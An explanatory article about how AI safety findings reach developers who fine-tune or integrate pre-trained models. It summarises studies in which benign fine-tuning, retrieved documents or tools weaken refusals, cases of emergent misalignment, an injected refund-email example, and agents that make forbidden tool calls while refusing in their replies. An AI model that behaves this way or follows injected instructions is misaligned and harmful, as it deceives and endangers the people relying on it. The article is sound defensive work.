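# The knowledge transfer gap between AI safety research and downstream developers who build on pre-trained models

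## Who builds on other people's models, and what is the knowledge transfer gap?

The knowledge transfer gap in AI safety is the difference between what safety research has established and what developers who build on existing AI models know and apply. It can arise because the people who train large models and study how they fail are mostly not the people who turn those models into products. Training a model from scratch takes money and expertise that few organisations have, so a software team usually starts from a pre-trained model, which somebody else has already trained on a large body of data. The phrase comes from a study of such teams, *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025).

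The upstream developer is the organisation that trained and released the model, such as Meta, OpenAI or Alibaba. Some upstream developers let customers use a model only through an online programming interface (API). Others release the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, usually on a model hub. Hugging Face runs the largest hub, where anyone can download or upload models.

The term "downstream developer" has no generally accepted definition, as Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) note in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. They count anyone who modifies another party's model and exclude firms that use one as it is. Their definition of modification is broad, though. It includes scaffolding, which is ordinary program code around a model that structures its reasoning or lets it act as an agent, and their examples include changes to the prompt. By that standard,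 very few businesses use a model entirely as it is. Williams and colleagues had reason to draw a line somewhere, because they were looking for a group that regulators could target. But a firm that connects an unmodified model to its customer records also needs safety knowledge, so "downstream developer" below means anyone who fine-tunes another party's model or builds it into software, changed or unchanged.

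### One product, from the hub to the customer

Suppose a ten-person online bicycle parts shop wants an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about orders and returns. The steps in this example are ordinary.

Its only programmer starts by choosing a model on a hub. At this point the upstream developer has nearly all the safety information, including what went into the safety training (the part of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended) and which tests the model did badly on. The programmer has the model card, if there is one. A model card is a document published with a model that describes its uses, tests, limits and risks. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found a card for 67% of them, with a median length of about 238 words.

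The programmer may also end up with a model that no upstream developer has tested. Many of the models on a hub are derivatives, which somebody made by modifying another model and then shared. Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives tend to have shorter model cards than their parents, with more templates and automatically generated text. Some derivatives have "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, which is hub slang for a model whose refusals somebody has deliberately removed. Four of the thirty models on the first page of Hugging Face's *Models* list in late October 2026 had such names, and one of them, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, showed 1.73 million downloads. A derivative whose maker accidentally weakened its refusals has no such label, and the maker may well be unaware of the change.

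Next the programmer trains the model on a few thousand old customer emails so that it answers in the shop's own style. This is called fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, and it changes the model's weights. Here it is benign fine-tuning, because the emails contain nothing harmful and the shop doesn't want to make the model less safe. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets still damaged safety training. The upstream developer's test results are now for a different model from the one in the product. The shop doesn't know how the emails affected the model's refusals, and the upstream developer has probably never heard of the shop. Researchers know that the effect exists, but nobody will know whether it happened here until somebody tests this particular model.

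The next stage is integration, which means building the model into an application through prompts, documents and tools, without changing its weights. Many firms skip fine-tuning and start here. The programmer writes standing instructions, gives the assistant the returns policy and the incoming mail, and lets it issue refunds. Only the shop knows what its assistant can read and do, so now the upstream developer is the one missing information. Williams and colleagues argue that downstream developers often lack the access and information to spot a risk in the underlying model, and that upstream developers are unlikely to foresee the risks of every modification.

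Research on prompt injection matters most at this stage. Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or message that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a customer's email might tell the assistant to refund an order that never existed. One defence is a guardrail, which is a filter or rule outside the model that checks its inputs, outputs or actions. For example, a program could block any refund above £50 until a person approves it, whether or not the email fooled the model.

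Before launch, the programmer tests whether the assistant works by asking it sixty typical questions and reading the answers. Researchers have published tests for refusals and for resistance to injected instructions, but the programmer would have to know about them and run them on the finished assistant rather than trust results for the original model.

After release, the shop sees the failures first, in complaints and logs. If the upstream developer later discovers a weakness in the original model, the shop finds out only if somebody there is still paying attention. If the programmer uploads the fine-tuned model to the hub, the shop also becomes a supplier. Laufer and colleagues traced a family of models that began with a language model from IBM and grew to 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and only two of those had descendants, so the other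 128 all descend from one of those two fine-tuned models. If the makers of those two left a warning off their model cards, a developer further down would have had to look back through the earlier models' cards to find it.

### How many downstream developers are there?

Nobody has a good count of the people who build on other people's models. Models are easier to count, and Hugging Face's own counter showed 3,192,960 in late October 2026, including both original models and derivatives.

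The best figures on derivatives are for Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, but they don't agree. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 in March, or over 200,000 including every model tagged with the name. Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, gave a total of 151,448, with 180 to 210 new derivatives a day. At that pace the total would have been about 175,000 by the end of November, which is consistent with the figure of more than 170,000 from the autumn report, as relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August, according to Fortune (2026). Much of the difference probably depends on what counts as a derivative. The term can cover a fine-tuned model, a merger of two models or a quantised copy (one compressed to run on cheaper hardware), and Hugging Face can link a model to its parent only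 if the metadata names one.

Most of these models get little use. The summer report, as summarized in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, found that 85.6% of the hub's models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that only 7% of downloads went to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original. The total of three million models is therefore a poor guide to the number of products, and anyone trying to get safety information to many developers at once could sensibly start with a few hundred popular models.

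Tens of thousands of organisations seems a safe minimum for the number of downstream developers, and with hobbyists included the number could run to millions. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025, and more than 30% of the Fortune 500 had verified accounts there. Many of those users only download things, however, and hub figures can miss firms that reach a closed model through an API. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which sells such access, grew from over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Their own 2025 estimate was that downstream developers number "in the thousands", which looks much too low if firms that integrate an unmodified model count as well. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Stanford count of more than 5 million AI-related projects on the code-sharing site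 GitHub in late 2025.

Some builders are AI agents. According to the autumn report, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven of the new repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026. A repository can hold a model, a dataset or a small application. An agent that picks a model and fine-tunes it for somebody needs the same safety knowledge as the bicycle shop's programmer, and may be the only one involved that opens the model card.

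### Four places to lose a finding

Gao and colleagues use "knowledge transfer gap" without defining it tightly. They have in mind a distance between research and regulation on one side and everyday engineering on the other, and they suggest better documentation from model makers and a practical checklist for developers. To look for the gap in any particular case, it helps to split the transfer into four steps:

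1. Somebody publishes a finding.
2. The finding reaches the developer.
3. The developer sees that it bears on the work in hand.
4. The developer acts on it.

In 2023, researchers published the finding that harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's refusals, which completed the first step of transferring that knowledge. Other knowledge is never published, for instance when an upstream developer finds a weakness while testing its own model and keeps the result to itself.

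It is harder to reach the shop, whose programmer does not read machine-learning papers and would have to come across the finding on the model card, in the instructions for the fine-tuning software or by luck. Even then, the programmer may take it for a warning about people who ask chatbots how to make weapons, and not realize that it applies to a bicycle shop's assistant. Or the programmer may understand that the assistant needs another round of tests, but launch without them because the spring sale starts on Monday.

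The losses at each stage multiply. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if a published finding reached half of all developers, half of those saw that it applied to them, and half of those acted on it, only one developer in eight would have acted. The other seven look the same from outside because each has released an untested assistant. But four never received the finding, two received it and did not see its relevance, and one knew it applied and went ahead anyway. A clearer model card might help some of the first six but would do little for the seventh, who needs time, or a customer or regulator who asks to see the test results.

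The knowledge transfer gap concerns what developers know and apply, which is related to product safety but distinct from it. It does not include cases where a developer considers a finding, reasonably decides that the risk is small, and takes no action. A product can also be safe without its developer knowing why, for example if the fine-tuning service automatically repeats the safety tests.

### Two meanings of "AI safety"

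The third step, seeing that a finding is relevant, is difficult because researchers and developers often mean different things by "AI safety". To many researchers, it means preventing misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its makers did not intend, or catastrophic misuse, such as help with building a biological weapon. Developers of ordinary software usually mean more immediate problems. When Gao and colleagues asked their interviewees an open question about AI safety, one talked about answers that broke local law or gave offence. Another named privacy and hallucination, where a model presents false statements as fact. A third listed stolen data, racist outputs, serious bugs in code copied from a model, and jailbreaking, which means using prompts to get around a model's safety training. Common themes across the interviews were false answers, privacy leaks, bias and unreliability.

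The interviewers contributed to this by steering the conversation back to concrete technical failures, the study's subject, when somebody raised topics like superintelligence replacing humans. The interviews are therefore weak evidence that developers never think about the larger dangers, though the answers to the opening question are better evidence of what comes to mind first. Safety also has an older meaning, which Gao and colleagues trace to the engineering of physical systems, where it is freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to health, property or the environment. By that definition, a shop's AI assistant that invents a returns policy is not a safety problem.

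Researchers' and developers' vocabularies overlap more than they seem to. Both groups worry about jailbreaking, and the work on fine-tuning matters to both, although researchers tend to describe it in terms of harmful requests and a shop would care more about an assistant that insults a customer. A developer can easily skip a paper with "safety" in the title, assuming it is about somebody else's problem. The confusion also affects how developers answer when asked what they know. A developer who checks every answer for invented facts can sincerely say that the team takes AI safety seriously without knowing that fine-tuning may have changed what the model refuses to do.

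## What happens to a model's safety when it is fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's refusals, and nobody can yet reliably predict when it will. The developer may get no warning, because a model can lose some of its refusals while it gets better at its new task.

### The 2023 experiments

Most later work starts from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models that already had safety training, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They used widely used datasets with no harmful purpose. They trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, which consist of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to talk about images. Each run went through the data once, and the Llama runs followed the official settings.

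They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
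| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The rate went up in all five cases. Most answers still did not receive the worst rating, so a developer who tried two or three harmful requests by hand could easily have seen nothing wrong. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning succeeded more often than others. Larger learning rates (bigger changes to the weights at each step) and smaller batches of examples generally weakened safety more, while extra passes through the data did not reliably do so.

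### Newer models have the same weakness

Both of those models are now very old. The best recent evidence comes from *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), in which Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight newer chat models, including models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Of these, 84 complied with at least 10 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the original model did, which was the study's threshold for weakened refusals.

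The kind of data made a big difference. Three of the datasets (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca) contain general instructions with answers, and 81 of the 90 models trained on them weakened. The other two contain school maths problems and medical exam questions, and only 3 of those 48 models weakened. For example, the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it began to plan the robbery, but after training on the same amount of maths data, it still refused.

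Narrow, task-like data can also make a model less safe. All three exceptions were versions of one model, OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after it trained on the maths problems. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned another model on a narrow, mundane dataset of 16,000 messenger-style conversations with summaries. Its rate of harmful answers rose from about 7% to between 36% and 39%. They had done the safety training themselves, and it was probably less robust than a large company's. These results don't settle whether the bicycle shop's old customer emails would affect a model more like maths problems or more like general instructions.

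The fine-tuning method also matters. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. LoRA, a very common method that takes fewer computing resources, freezes those weights and trains a small set of added ones. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate of harmful answers from 6.2% to 75.4%, on the same kind of test that Qi and colleagues used. With LoRA, the rate was 2.4% after 100 examples, lower than at the start, but 44.8% after 5,000, so LoRA seems to delay the damage more than prevent it.

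The 75.4% figure comes from a model that went through those 100 examples five times at a fairly high learning rate. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. After 5,000 examples the score was 28.0%, barely above the 25% or so expected from guessing. A developer would probably notice that a model had become that much worse overall. But Cao and colleagues used a lower learning rate for their own full fine-tuning, and those models still complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests.

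GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, became less likely to fulfil harmful requests when Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it on Alpaca and on Dolly through OpenAI's online service (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*). They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards of its own, and a safety evaluation did appear in the service's log. The 2023 figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo may therefore not apply to hosted services now, though some hosted services may lack such safeguards.

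### Why would harmless data do this?

The simplest explanation is that safety training mostly affects how a reply begins. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also found that even a model with no safety training can continue a refusal once it has started one. The version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when they supplied the opening words "I apologize, but I cannot".

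They also compared the two versions token by token, using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. On harmful answers, the versions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. A plausible reason is that people who write example refusals for companies' safety training refuse from the first word, and hardly anyone writes a reply that starts to explain a crime and then stops.

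If that is right, benign fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety by changing how its replies begin. Training on thousands of answers that comply from the first words would make the model more likely to open that way in general, including after a harmful request. Once a reply had begun that way, the safety training would have little effect on the rest of it.

Qi and colleagues measured this process token by token for harmful training data but only argued that it also happens with harmless data. Guo and colleagues later tested it more directly by taking models that had lost their refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples and starting each reply with an apology. Harmful answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in a model that had received 10,000 examples of extra safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one that had received only 256. The opening words clearly matter a lot, but the second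 model still gave harmful answers about a third of the time after apologizing, so fine-tuning had changed more than how its replies began.

#### Overlap with the safety data

Hsiung and colleagues looked at the upstream developer's data instead. They hypothesized that safety training is more fragile when its examples resemble the later fine-tuning data. To test this, they measured how similar each safety example was to the fine-tuning data, representing every example as a list of numbers taken from inside a model. They trained one model on the 5,000 most similar safety examples and another on the 5,000 least similar, then fine-tuned both on Alpaca.

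The model with similar safety data ended at 44.7% harmful answers and the other at 39.7%. Both started at about 7%, so fine-tuning on Alpaca added at least 33 points to each, and similarity accounts for a difference of 5. The paper's headline figure of about 10 points matches runs that also mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data (27.7% against 17.3%). With just 1,000 safety examples, the pattern held only partly, because a random selection did worse than the most similar one.

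Similarity therefore probably plays a fairly small part. Downstream developers would also find similarity hard to use, because upstream developers rarely publish their safety data.

#### Some examples do more damage than others

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B during training on 5,000 Dolly examples. As a reference, they worked out which way the weights move when a model becomes safer or more harmful. Ordinary training on Dolly pushed the weights steadily in the harmful direction and hardly moved them in the safe one. The model's score on an automatic safety measure fell from about 5 to below 1.

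This gives a way to score each training example. For an example *z*, they calculate how the weights would change after one training step on *z* alone, and then:

risk(*z*) = movement in the harmful direction − movement in the safe direction

They scale the weight changes to a standard size and add up the results across the parts of the model being trained. A higher score means that the example pulls the model further toward the harmful version, even if its text is innocent and a filter for offensive words would not catch it.

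Dropping the riskiest examples appears to reduce the damage from fine-tuning without preventing it. Guo and colleagues tried something close to this, using two older ranking methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that should have done the least damage to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Harmful answers still rose to 52.7% with one ranking and 66.7% with the other, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. In the version with 10,000 extra safety examples, one of the rankings did worse than random selection. They did not test Wang and colleagues' score, which may work better.

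Studies also disagree somewhat about when safety is lost. In the Qwen3-8B run, most of the loss came late in training, although the weights had moved most early on, so a check partway through might have looked reassuring. Cao and colleagues found a quicker effect in runs that ended with weakened refusals, where harmful compliance had typically risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after an eighth of the training.

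#### The model can still tell which requests are harmful

In 2023, Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes: the model might forget its safety training, or training for helpfulness might work against that training. The 2026 work counts against the simplest version of forgetting, in which the model can no longer tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that take the numbers a model computes internally as input. They fitted probes to each original model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the user's request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

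The difference appeared a few tokens later, at the last point before the reply starts. In the models with weakened refusals, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had typically shrunk to 38% of its original size. In the other models it was still 87%. The requests that a model went on to comply with had moved furthest toward the harmless side. Harmfulness still registers inside the model, but it has less effect on the state from which the reply begins. (A probe can only show that information is present, not that the model uses it, and on requests from unfamiliar sources the earlier reading weakened a little too.)

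Guo and colleagues reached much the same view by other methods and call it a "routing" problem. The two groups disagree about where in the network it arises. A model processes text through a series of layers, and Guo and colleagues place the problem in the last ones. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's internal state after the final layer with the original model's, the fine-tuned model regained 96.9% of its preference for refusing.

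That result isn't decisive, because swapping the state after the final layer would restore the refusal wherever the damage began. That state already contains the results of all the earlier layers and almost completely determines the next token. Their better evidence is that refusals became 11.2 times more sensitive to small weight changes in the last layer. Cao and colleagues saw weakened and unweakened models diverge much earlier, between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, with the largest loss in the last third. Damage that starts in the middle and grows toward the end would fit both sets of measurements.

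Most of this is compatible with the idea that safety training mainly affects the openings of a model's answers. The findings on training data are harder to reconcile with that idea. Fraser and colleagues had a small Llama model answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. It became much less harmful than models trained on the datasets' original answers, which suggests that the new content causes most of the harm, rather than training itself. Nobody has fully explained why fine-tuning on 1,600 everyday instructions should damage safety so much more than fine-tuning on 1,600 maths problems.

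### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training on flawed data can also make a model harmful in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on programming answers that contained security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It was most pronounced in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

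Two comparisons help narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code when the user's request said the code was for teaching or research. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, stresses that the teaching version kept the original insecure answers and changed only the requests. So the insecure code alone can't explain the change. It seems to matter whether the answer looks like a betrayal of the person asking.

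Giordani thinks training on insecure code wears away earlier safety training and lets older behaviour return, so "emergent" is the wrong word for it. He compared three versions of the Qwen coding model: one without safety training, one with it, and one further trained on insecure code. The safety-trained version assigned a low probability to a reply in which the assistant wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The other two assigned it much higher probabilities, which were very close to each other. He also found that the insecure examples and the teaching examples often pushed the weights in opposing directions, although both trained the model to produce the same text.

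Erosion probably explains part of emergent misalignment, but not all of it. Harmless code can also weaken refusals, as Code-Alpaca did in most of Cao and colleagues' models, yet secure code did not produce emergent misalignment. In a product, weakened refusals matter when somebody makes a harmful request, whereas emergent misalignment can appear in reply to an innocent question, so a test made up only of harmful requests could miss it.

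Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect varied a lot from one test question to another, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would answer badly. They also tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning dataset. None of the strong runs learned the task equally well while behaving better overall, so changing the training settings is not an obvious fix.

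For the bicycle shop, the nearest equivalent would be a batch of old emails in which staff misled customers about refunds. We can only guess whether training on them would affect the assistant's other behaviour, as the insecure code did. But removing them would take little work, and the shop wouldn't want the assistant to copy them anyway.

### An audit of models that people have shared

In these experiments, researchers did the fine-tuning themselves. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) instead tested models that other people had made and shared on Hugging Face. They compared each derivative with the official "instruct" version of the same model, which has been through instruction and safety training. Their safety score averages five sets of tests, which include harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection, and runs from 0 to 100 (safest).

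| Original | Derivative | Change in safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B (no instruction training) | −17.47 |
| | Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.16 |
| | Instruct-v2-FC | −5.65 |
| | code-instruct | −3.05 |
| | CyberXP_Agent | −1.98 |
| | Abliterated | −1.92 |
| | APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.09 |
| | Vikhr-Instruct | +6.19 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Sushi-Coder | −13.45 |
| | hh_harmful | −2.66 |
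| | DynaGuard-1.7B | +0.46 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.47 |

The model at the top of the table is the earlier model from which Meta made the instruct version, so it never had that version's safety training to lose. Excluding it lowers the average loss among the Llama models from 4.9 points (39.13 ÷ 8) to about 3.1 (21.66 ÷ 7). Aegis-SFT-DPO accounts for much of the remaining average, and the median loss among the seven models is 2.0. One of the seven, Vikhr-Instruct, became safer.

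The Qwen group gained 0.7 points on average, entirely because of Qwen3-1.7B-FC. The other three models lost an average of 5.2. While Qwen3-1.7B-FC improved, its score for avoiding unnecessary refusals fell by almost 30 points. A model that refuses many harmless requests will tend to do well on a test of refusing harmful ones, but it will be of little use for serving customers in a shop.

These averages are weak evidence. Han and Takahashi chose the models partly for their documentation, not at random, and included some that someone had deliberately made unsafe. Three AI judges voted on each answer and were unanimous only 22.4% of the time. The "Abliterated" model lost less than 2 points, which is odd given its name. The instruct version of this small Llama model scored only 55.8, so perhaps it had few reliable refusals to lose. Results for larger models were mixed. Four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B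 were on average 1.4 points safer than the original, and four derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B were on average 2.3 points less safe.

The audit therefore gives plenty of evidence that public derivatives vary, but little that a typical one has lost most of its safety training. Even without the untrained Llama model, the changes range from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 18. A model's stated purpose is a poor guide to how much its safety changes. For example, code-instruct and Sushi-Coder are both for programming, but one lost about 3 points and the other more than 13.

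### The same recipe can give different results

Fraser and colleagues set out to compare the safety of fine-tuned models but found that the scores themselves were unstable. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, saving 150 versions along the way, and measured what share of 440 unsafe instructions each version fulfilled.

One set of runs kept the model, data and settings the same and changed only the random seed, which controls chance details of training such as the order of the examples. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model could score 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed and on chance in the answers, a difference of about 40 of the 440 instructions. Repeating the test on a single model also changed its score, and the scores of fine-tuned models varied more than those of the originals. One model refused to write a racist insult, then wrote one on another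 attempt.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7, which makes a model's answers more random, also made the fine-tuned Llama models more harmful on average. The Mistral models showed no clear difference.

Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but they link to the versions without instruction training. If they used those versions, part of the rise in harmful answers may come simply from the models learning to follow instructions. The variation between runs doesn't depend on which versions they used, and Cao and colleagues also found it in models that certainly had safety training. When they fine-tuned the same model on the same dataset with three different seeds, harmful compliance typically differed by 5 points, and by 26 in the worst case. In 4 of 40 combinations, the choice of seed determined whether the model's refusals counted as weakened.

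A model that fulfills a harmful request doesn't necessarily cause harm. Fraser and colleagues measured how offensive models' answers to hate-speech requests were. Fine-tuning made the Mistral model more toxic, but the Llama model mostly just fulfilled more requests, and some of its answers were too muddled to be offensive.

### What a fine-tuner should conclude

Developers who fine-tune a model should test the modified version, because the original's safety results do not carry over. Harmless training data, a small dataset, the use of LoRA and a good safety score for the original are weak reasons to skip the test. Some methods reduce or repair the damage to safety, but developers who use them still need to check that they worked.

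The most useful comparison is to run the same harmful requests on the original and fine-tuned models, with the standing instructions and temperature that customers will get. The developer should ask each question more than once and include plenty of ordinary questions, which can reveal needless refusals and unprompted bad behaviour. If the shop retrains its assistant next month, even on the same emails, it has a new model and needs to run the tests again.

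The test also has to be big enough to catch infrequent failures. Suppose a fine-tuned assistant complies with 2% of harmful requests. If the shop tried 60 harmful requests, it would have about a 30% chance of seeing no failures (0.98^60). With 440 requests, the size of Fraser and colleagues' test, the chance would be about 1 in 7,000.

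## What new risks appear when a model is built into an application?

Even developers who don't change a model's weights can't rely on its published safety results. Most safety tests put a harmful question to the model by itself and check the answer. An application adds standing instructions, and often documents, tools and guardrails, any of which can change how the model behaves. The same model can therefore be safer in one product than in another.

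### Adding documents

Many business assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a user asks a question, a search program finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the model's prompt. The bicycle shop's assistant could look up the returns policy this way. Because RAG reduces invented answers, a developer might expect it to make a model safer, as long as the documents are harmless.

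An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested that expectation on eleven models with 5,592 harmful questions. They asked each question with no documents, then again with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave many more unsafe answers with the paragraphs, even though only 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs contained a harmful answer. Some of the rates of unsafe answers were:

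| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B (v0.3) | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Gemma's low figures are misleading because it used documents poorly and also refused 22.2% of harmless questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on both counts.

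An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers and found that models sometimes put harmless information to harmful use. For example, a model turned a passage about police tracking vehicles into advice on escaping the police. Models also added dangerous knowledge of their own, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that a request to summarise sources is unlike the requests in safety training. Their experiment can't separate the effect of the documents from that of the request, because they changed the instructions when they added the documents.

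*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), a later study, controlled the documents more tightly. It tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. All five models were most harmful when the documents included the answer. With on-topic documents that lacked it, Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly more harmful than with no documents, and Phi-4 was slightly more harmful. The other three were about as safe as with no documents, or safer. Every model was safest with random documents, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the added harm.

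Safe documents therefore make some models less safe, but probably fewer than the 2025 results suggest. An and colleagues counted a document as unsafe only when two AI judges agreed, so some of their sets of "safe" documents may have contained useful parts of an answer.

Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents but the least safe with on-topic ones, so a developer who chooses a model by its safety without documents may not get the safest one for their application. A quick test of the finished assistant can also mislead, because many of the refusals with random documents only said that the documents lacked the information. If the shop's assistant responds to a dangerous question by saying that the returns policy doesn't cover it, the shop has learned little about how the assistant would respond if it could also search the web.

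### Adding tools

An agent can take actions as well as answer questions. To look up an order or send a payment, for example, the model writes a structured request, called a tool call, and ordinary software carries it out.

Models refuse harmful requests less often when they act as agents. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) compared similar harmful requests written as agent tasks and as chat questions. GPT-4o refused 50.0% of the agent tasks and 72.7% of the chat questions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 88.6% and 95.5%. The requests were not identical, so the wording may account for some of the difference.

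In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) removed that problem by giving eleven newer models the same requests with and without tools. Each request combined text with a picture, and the tools let the model zoom in, label objects, read text or run code. With tools, the rate of failing to refuse rose for all eleven models. The average went from about 32% to 38%, with increases of 2.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo.

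The information the tools return does not seem to be the main cause of the failures. When Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture, the failure rate hardly changed (34.0% against 34.2%). They suggest that a harmful request becomes less prominent as the record of tool use grows. Repeating the request just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6%, and a developer could easily do the same.

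Tools also changed how replies began. Among requests that a model refused both with and without tools, 81% of replies without tools opened with a refusal or a safety concern, compared with 48% of replies with tools. The rest began by describing the picture. This change could matter if safety training works largely through the first few words of a reply, as the fine-tuning research suggests.

#### Refusing in words only

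An agent can also refuse a request in its reply after already carrying it out. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models in 17,420 simulated conversations in fields such as finance, employment and law. The models had tools that could access personal data, and most of the conversations were attempts to get them to misuse those tools.

With ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of these attempts, and the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Adding a paragraph about privacy and authorisation raised these rates to 95% for Claude and 38% to 73% for the others. But in about 5% of the runs with that paragraph, the model made a forbidden call and then refused in its final reply. GPT-5.2 sometimes blanked out personal details in its reply but included them in its tool calls.

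These figures probably overstate the danger in a typical product. Most of the scenarios used jailbreaks, and in four of the six fields any call to a tool that held sensitive data counted as forbidden. Claude's lead came mainly from using tools less. Among runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. A customer-service assistant has to look up orders, so it can't stay safe by not using its tools.

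Warnings also had limited effect in *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), which tested seven small open models with a tool for opening web pages. Safety warnings in the prompt, the tool's description or both reduced the share of harmful requests that led to a tool call by an average of 14.2 percentage points. With both warnings in place, that share still ranged from 6% to 72%, depending on the model.

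Cartagena and Teixeira also tried a guardrail that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' output. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, but with ordinary instructions, the share of runs in which personal data reached the reply fell by 6 to 31 percentage points.

### Prompt injection is still unsolved

In the experiments so far, the user asks the model for something harmful. Prompt injection can come from someone else, so the user may be innocent.

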